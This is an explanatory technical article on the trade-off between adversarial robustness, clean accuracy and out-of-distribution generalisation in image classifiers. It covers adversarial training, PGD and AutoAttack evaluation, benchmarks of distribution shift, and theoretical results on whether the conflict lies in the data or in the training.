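# Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation as competing goals in neural network training

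## What the two goals are and how they are measured

A neural network is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. It generalises out of distribution if it stays accurate on data unlike the data it learned from, such as photographs taken in other weather or in another country. A system that has to work outside the laboratory may need both, but theory and experiments since about 2018 have cast doubt on whether training for one helps with the other. They have also raised the question of whether adversarial robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, because a small change to a picture is easy to define and measure.

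### Classifiers and their features

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Studies often use two labelled image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as cat and truck. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe a deep network as a chain of simple functions, or layers, each of which works on the output of earlier ones. For the present subject it helps to cut this chain just before its last link. Everything before the cut is a feature extractor h, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x), the image's features. The last layer is linear: it multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b, which gives one score, or logit,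 for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W\,h(x) + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

The network predicts the class to which it assigns the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss L over the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

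Under this procedure, the extractor may compute any features that lower the loss. A network that classifies birds may learn to use the shape of the bill, which is a core feature, meaning a property that determines the label under every distribution considered. It may also learn to use the water behind the bird, which is a spurious feature, meaning one that is correlated with the label in the training data but need not be elsewhere.

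### Adversarial examples and the size of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change has to be chosen carefully because most networks withstand random noise until its variance becomes very large, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out. But almost any correctly classified image has some tiny perturbation that makes the network misclassify it.

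The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value. Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by a little more than 2/255, but the attacker may instead change a single value by half its range.

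*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Earlier work chose these sizes so that the true label should stay the same anywhere inside the budget. The budgets do not cover every attack, such as rotating an image or altering its colours, and Croce and colleagues call resistance to attacks within them necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

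Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, and impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy because an attack can miss adversarial examples. It is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

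### Adversarial training and PGD

The standard way to make a network robust is to train it on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this practice its usual mathematical form, a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

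Here 𝒟 is the distribution of images x with labels y, and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss small even under that change. In practice, the two alternate. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, replaces the images with their adversarial versions, and takes one ordinary training step on them. Variants change the loss. TRADES, for example, adds to the ordinary loss a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack.

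The attack inside the loop is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge (the projection).
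5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against attacks that take seven steps of size 2 and can change each pixel value by at most 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. If a pixel value starts at 100 and every step pushes it up, it reaches the limit of 108 after four steps and stays there.

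The group had little reason to expect this to work, because the loss is a highly irregular function of the image and a gradient method might get stuck at a poor solution. To check, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network that withstands PGD would therefore withstand those attacks too. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images from the training distribution). The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy.

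### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

The conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks trained in this way, but it fails badly for defences that make the gradient unreliable. PGD follows the gradient to find adversarial examples, so when the gradient is unreliable, the attack fails even though many adversarial examples remain close to the input. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the model look more robust than it is.

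*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It may contain an operation with no useful derivative, add randomness that makes a single gradient estimate wrong, or run so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on them. The paper also lists reasons for suspicion, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradient beating one with it, or an attack that may change images by any amount still failing on some of them.

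Masking can arise from something as innocent as the scale of the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

and every coefficient in it goes to zero as the network's confidence $p_y$ goes to 1. Take two classes with scores 10 and 0. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, small but usable. Multiply both scores by 100 and no prediction changes, yet the wrong class now has a probability of $e^{-1000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient vanishes and PGD has nothing to follow.

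Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method on a different loss, which divides the lead of the correct class by another difference between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect;
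- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. One CIFAR-10 model in the tests had an apparent robust accuracy of 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble.

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One of the largest drops was for a defence that Wang and Zhang published in 2019. It had a clean accuracy of 92.82% and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have been strong evidence that a network can achieve both. Under AutoAttack its robust accuracy was 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of the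 plainer model by Mądry and colleagues. A defence therefore has to be tested in this way before anyone can claim that it avoids the trade-off.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested a defence that had 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack designed around that defence's specific mechanism reduced the figure to 29.52%.

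### Three ways in which data can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data, and it can occur without anyone intending harm. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on such test data without any attack, and it depends heavily on what has changed.

**Common corruptions** are noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 of them, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images to create ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions. The main formal difference from adversarial robustness is that scores are averaged over corruption types and severities, rather than based on the worst permitted change for each image and model. The changes can also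 be larger than adversarial ones, since heavy fog shifts many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Many papers report the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and then averages the results.

**Natural shifts** come from changes in how images are collected, without any editing. For ObjectNet, researchers asked people to photograph household items at odd angles and in unexpected rooms. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet-trained network on those classes without retraining it. A milder case is ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the collection of ImageNet's test set as closely as they could.

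A **broken spurious correlation** is a shift in which one misleading feature no longer goes with the label as it did in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A network that relies on the background can still have high average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

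ImageNet-9 applies the idea to ImageNet by grouping its classes into nine broad categories and placing each object on new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the background comes from an image of the same category, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from an image of a random category. *Noise or Signal* (2020) defines the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so traces of the editing do not distort the comparison. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the images one by one, keeping the object, its position and its size fixed so that only the background differs.

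These kinds overlap. ObjectNet also breaks the link between objects and their usual surroundings, but it changes much else too, so a low score on it is harder to explain than a low score on Waterbirds.

### Effective robustness

Networks with higher clean accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found this relation to be so regular among 78 ordinary ImageNet models that clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. A better shifted score may therefore reflect nothing more than a better classifier. Effective robustness, written ρ, corrects for that by subtracting the shifted accuracy β that one would expect from an ordinary model f with the same clean accuracy:

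$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose model A scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is ahead on both. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 67% on the shifted images, and those with 90% reach 79%, then A has an effective robustness of +8 points and B has −3.

That does not make A the better choice. If A were B's architecture trained with a robust method, that method would have lowered shifted accuracy by one point. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they say a useful method should improve both this and effective robustness. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so a paper that reports only effective robustness can make a drop in shifted accuracy look like an improvement.

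### Three questions and four views

Papers on this subject often write "robustness" without saying which kind, and the word can refer to any of three cells in this table.

| | Images from the training distribution | Images from another distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | clean accuracy | shifted accuracy |
| **Attack within a budget** | robust accuracy | robust accuracy under shift |

Whether robust training lowers clean accuracy is a question about the upper left cell alone. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmark settings. This does not show that the loss is unavoidable. Whether robust training lowers accuracy on shifted images is a separate question, and the answer could differ between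 fog, new photographs and swapped backgrounds. Testing whether robustness itself survives a shift requires attacking the shifted images. The min-max formula does not guarantee that it will, because it averages only over the training distribution. A network could still recognise birds in fog but lose its resistance to attack there.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) attributes the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy to the data. Some features that help to predict the label are also easy for an attacker to reverse, so making a network robust can lower its clean accuracy even with unlimited training examples. Other researchers argue that classifiers that are both accurate and robust do exist for realistic tasks, but are not found because of too little data and imperfect training methods. Researchers also disagree about shifted accuracy.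 Some argue that robust training makes a network rely more on spurious features such as the background, which can be harder to alter within a small perturbation budget than the fine detail of the object. Others argue that robust training helps on shifted data because it stops the network from depending on faint patterns that do not carry over from one dataset to the next.

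## The view that the conflict lies in the data

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple task and proved that the most accurate possible classifier for it is fragile. They argued that image classification may resemble this task. If it does, more training images and computing power would only bring a network closer to a fragile classifier.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 features:

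$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first feature agrees with the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the others is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, and they are independent given the label. With η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, because guessing the label from its sign is right 51.2% of the time.

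Together, though, the weak features predict the label far better than the strong one does. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and a classifier takes their average. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves the mean of their average to −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. Each change is tiny compared with the feature's spread, but all 10,000 changes push in the same direction. Their combined Euclidean length is 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, which equals the distance between the centres of the two classes. The strong feature moves at most from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign.

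### The bound on robust accuracy

The theorem states that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η or more. This bound applies to all classifiers, including linear ones and networks of any size.

To see why, take the attacker just described, who needs no knowledge of the classifier. After the attack, the weak features of an input from class +1 have the same distribution as those of a clean input from class −1. The two kinds of input differ only in how often x₁ is positive. Let q₊ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when x₁ = +1 and the weak features point to class −1, and let q₋ be the same probability when x₁ = −1. Then

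$$\text{robust accuracy on class } {+1} \;\le\; p\,q_+ + (1-p)\,q_-$$

$$\text{clean error on class } {-1} \;=\; (1-p)\,q_+ + p\,q_-$$

Since p is at least ½, the first sum is at most p/(1 − p) times the second. The same holds with the classes exchanged, and averaging over both gives the theorem.

In words, a classifier that wants to be right about the rare clean inputs with a misleading strong feature has to trust the weak features instead. The same trust makes it wrong about attacked inputs from the other class, which look identical and, for p = 0.95, are 19 times as common. The limits in that case are:

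| Clean accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, which is the limit in the last row. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

Unlimited data would not help, because ordinary training on ever more examples approaches the best possible classifier. With the numbers above, that classifier weighs the strong feature against the average of the weak ones and reaches 99.95% clean accuracy but at most 0.6% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, for η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training gave it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training set the weights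 of all the weak features to zero, which made both accuracies equal to p.

### Signs of the pattern in images

The group looked for the same behaviour in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, with each pixel as a feature. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the attacker's budget. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also gave a robust classifier. As the group added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

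With few training examples, adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of deep networks, most clearly on MNIST, much as other forms of data augmentation do. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Leaving half of the images in each batch unaltered raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7%, but lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 37.6%.

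Over this range, the loss grew as the training set grew, whereas one might expect it to shrink if a shortage of data were the cause. But the range ends at 50,000 images, and the loss might shrink again with far more.

### Robust error as a sum, and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

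$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Natural error R_nat is the share of inputs that the classifier f gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error R_bdy is the share of inputs that f gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy.

Lowering a classifier's natural error can raise its robust error. In the paper's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels alternate, without noise, between stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary and is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. This 50% is the lowest robust error possible in the example.

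The decomposition led directly to the TRADES loss. Both parts count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth substitute. They proved that the resulting expression is an upper bound on the excess robust error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions. For networks with several classes, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big) \Big]$$

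The second term penalises predictions that change under attack, whether or not the prediction for x was correct. Standard adversarial training has no separate term for clean accuracy. In TRADES, the weight 1/λ sets how heavily boundary error counts relative to natural error. To find the worst x′, the method runs PGD from a slightly perturbed copy of x, because at x itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

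Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight on robustness increases, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 11, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% across the whole range of weights, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. The paper suggests that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

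These figures are for one method, one network and one training set. The decomposition itself does not imply a conflict, since a classifier could have zero natural error and zero boundary error if the classes were far enough apart.

### Predictive but fragile features

Do real images contain anything like the weak features in the constructed task? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst permitted change:

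$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the task described above, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it. A weak feature's correlation goes from 0.03 to −0.03, so the feature is useful but fragile. Ordinary training uses both kinds of feature. On this account, an adversarial example works by reversing fragile features that the network was right to use on clean images.

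The group tested this by training a network on images that all appeared to have wrong labels. The procedure was:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result from scratch.
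5. Test the new network on the original test images with their correct labels.

If the small changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. But on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, it reached 63.3% when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training.

In a second, more telling version, every image of one class received the same new label, so that all dogs, for instance, were labelled as cats. A network that learned what a person sees in these images would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with a handful of broad classes, the first version of the experiment gave 87.9% and the second 64.4%. The second version also addresses the objection that the changes in the first may leak a little of what people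 see into the new labels. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of test accuracy.

The group also tried to remove fragile features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and built new training images that matched the originals only in the features the network used. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment using PGD attacks and found that, at the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the new images still contained fragile features.

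Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that do not rely on predictive features. They tested whether each attack also changed the outputs of copies of the network trained from other random starting points. If it did not, the attack had probably exploited a blind spot of one particular network. Such blind spots accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when only small perturbations were allowed, while larger attacks mostly changed predictive features. The group then designed examples to fool only a single network and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% returned to their correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes like this. Removing a blind spot need not reduce clean accuracy, so the fragile-features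 account can explain only part of what adversarial training does.

Another account attributes adversarial examples at least partly to the network. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that adversarial examples exploit superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. In its experiments on synthetic data with known features, adversarial training dropped exactly the fragile features, which left fewer to pack.

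### Theorems for unlimited data

Later work extended the argument beyond a single constructed task. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) call a trade-off fundamental if it holds even with infinite training data and unlimited computing power. Their attacker shifts the whole test distribution and may move some inputs a long way and others not at all, as long as the root-mean-square distance moved, a form of Wasserstein distance, is at most ε. Limiting the largest distance instead gives the usual budget for each input.

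Their clearest case is linear regression, where a model predicts a number y as xᵀθ and the error is the squared difference. The error under the worst shift has an exact formula:

$$\text{error under attack} = \Big(\sqrt{\text{clean error}} + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2$$

The best weights for clean data are the true ones, θ₀, but the error an attacker can add grows with the length of θ, so robustness favours smaller weights. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, θ₀ has length 1, and ε = 1. The true weights then have a clean error of 1 and an error under attack of 4. Halving them raises the clean error to 1.25 but lowers the error under attack to 2.62, and setting them to zero makes both errors 2. More data helps a learner estimate θ₀, but θ₀ does not minimise the error under attack.

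Mehrabi and colleagues found a trade-off in two other settings. In a network with one hidden layer and random, untrained first-layer weights, widening the layer from 250 to 1,000 units reduced both errors, but the trade-off between them remained. In linear classification of two Gaussian classes, the trade-off disappears if the attacker's changes are measured by Euclidean distance and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, because the same weights are then best for both goals.

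*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) gives a more general condition of this kind. Kumano studied a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The model reads labelled examples of a new task together with an input to classify, and infers the task from the examples without changing its weights. Each task has two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and a random rotation makes each task different. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is smaller than the length of μ.

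Given enough layers, adversarial training over many such tasks brings the model to the lowest robust error that any classifier could have. Imperfect training therefore plays no part in what it loses. With infinitely many tasks and examples, the model's weights for a task, leaving out the rotation, are proportional to

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. The best weights for clean data are Σ⁻¹μ. If the two vectors point in different directions, clean accuracy is lower than it could be, and no amount of data restores it.

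In one example, a classifier uses two uncorrelated features. The first has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The second is the better predictor because its means are three standard deviations from zero rather than two, but an attacker can easily reverse it because its means are close together. The best weights for clean data have a ratio of 2 to 30. They give 99.98% clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The best weights against that attacker have a ratio of about 3.2 to 1 and, by Kumano's formulas, give 85% robust and 98.2% clean accuracy.

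The loss of clean accuracy is zero only when there is no attacker or when μ lies within one eigenspace of Σ, which means that every direction that separates the classes has the same variance. In the example, the second case would occur if both standard deviations were equal or if one of the features did not differ between the classes. Adding τ then rescales the weights without changing their direction.

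Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers to tell apart pairs of image classes they had not seen in training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The second drop is about as large as the variation between runs.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input, rather than that the classes are Gaussian. Suppose that one label is more likely almost everywhere, but the other is slightly more likely in a narrow strip. A classifier can ignore the strip and predict the less likely label inside it, or switch labels there and leave inputs near both edges open to attack. In the worst case over such distributions, even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution loses some accuracy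 or robustness.

### What the theorems assume about the data

Each of these results holds for distributions that the researchers specified, and photographs may not resemble them. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict depends on p being less than 1. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and have 100% clean and robust accuracy. The theorem therefore assumes that robust features cannot classify every example correctly. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a similar task that has a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, but ordinary training produces a fragile one and only robust training produces the robust one. Measurements of the distances between images from different classes suggest that common image datasets may also allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier.

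The relabelling experiment does not show that the conflict is unavoidable either. It shows that images contain fragile features that predict the label, but the conflict is unavoidable only if those features carry information that robust features lack. If p were 1, the 10,000 weak features would still predict the label 99.87% of the time, and a classifier trained only on them would do just as well in the experiment, even though there would be no conflict.

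Averaging works so well in the constructed task partly because the noise in each weak feature is independent of the noise in the others, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels. If every pair of weak features had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of their average would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the average would have the right sign only 62% of the time. The theorem would still hold, but no classifier could do much better than the 95% that the strong feature gives, so there would be little clean accuracy to lose.

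The other theorems need similar conditions. Zhang and colleagues' stripes are so narrow that a permitted change can alter the true label, which the usual perturbation budgets for images are meant to prevent. Gaussian classes always overlap, so some inputs are ambiguous even without an attack. Mehrabi and colleagues also compare only models of a given type, such as linear ones. Zhang, Peng and Yang allow any classifier, but their result is for the worst case, and real datasets may be far from it. They cite a result by Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) that a classifier can be nearly optimal for both goals when the data have a hidden low-dimensional structure, as natural images might.

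A theorem from October 2026 suggests that robustness to attacks with a small budget ε reduces accuracy only slightly. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider classifiers of unlimited flexibility and compare the best decision boundary under attack with the best one for clean data. Within any bounded region, the two are at most a constant times ε apart if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Morris and colleagues require the data to have a continuous density, which rules out a feature that is always +1 or −1, and their constant can grow with the number of dimensions.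 A budget of 0.06 per feature is small for one feature, but across 10,000 features it covers the whole distance between the classes.

Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the objection that people seem to be both accurate and robust. They reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people are insensitive to. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a dataset, current networks may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that part in robust training. This second reply gives up much of the claim that the conflict lies in the data, since the loss would then occur because training fails to find the better classifier.

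## The view that the conflict comes from limited data and imperfect training

A classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust only if no permitted changes can turn images of two different classes into the same image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image datasets meet this condition, and concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods rather than from the data.

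### Distances between classes

For every training image, the group searched for the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. They then compared every test image with the training images in the same way. An attacker can move each image by up to ε, so the classes do not overlap if the smallest distance is more than 2ε.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
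|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The exceptions were a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets. In SVHN, the group had to leave out three of 73,257 training images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap is enough. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Let 𝒳ᵢ be the set of all possible images of class i, and classify an image by the closest of these sets:

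$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\; \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)$$

This classifier makes no mistakes on clean images or under any attack with a budget below r. In CIFAR-10, for example, a picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. An attack with a budget of 0.031 can raise the first distance to at most 0.031 and lower the others to no less than 0.181, so the classifier still answers "cat". The classifier is also smooth, in that the distances it compares never change faster than the image does.

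The task that Tsipras and colleagues used for their theorem does not meet the condition, because its two classes overlap.

### A classifier that exists but is hard to learn

The proof relies on having all possible images of each class, which nobody has. With only the training images, the rule becomes much like nearest-neighbour classification, and a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on finite datasets do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but argue that very similar images from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

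But the measured gaps between classes reveal little about what separates cats from dogs. Two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one pixel value differs a lot, which is true of almost any two photographs. If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, most images with different labels would still be more than 0.062 apart, so a robust classifier for those images would still exist, but it would be useless on new ones. Networks can learn such classifiers. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Dong and colleagues that networks can memorise adversarial examples with random labels.

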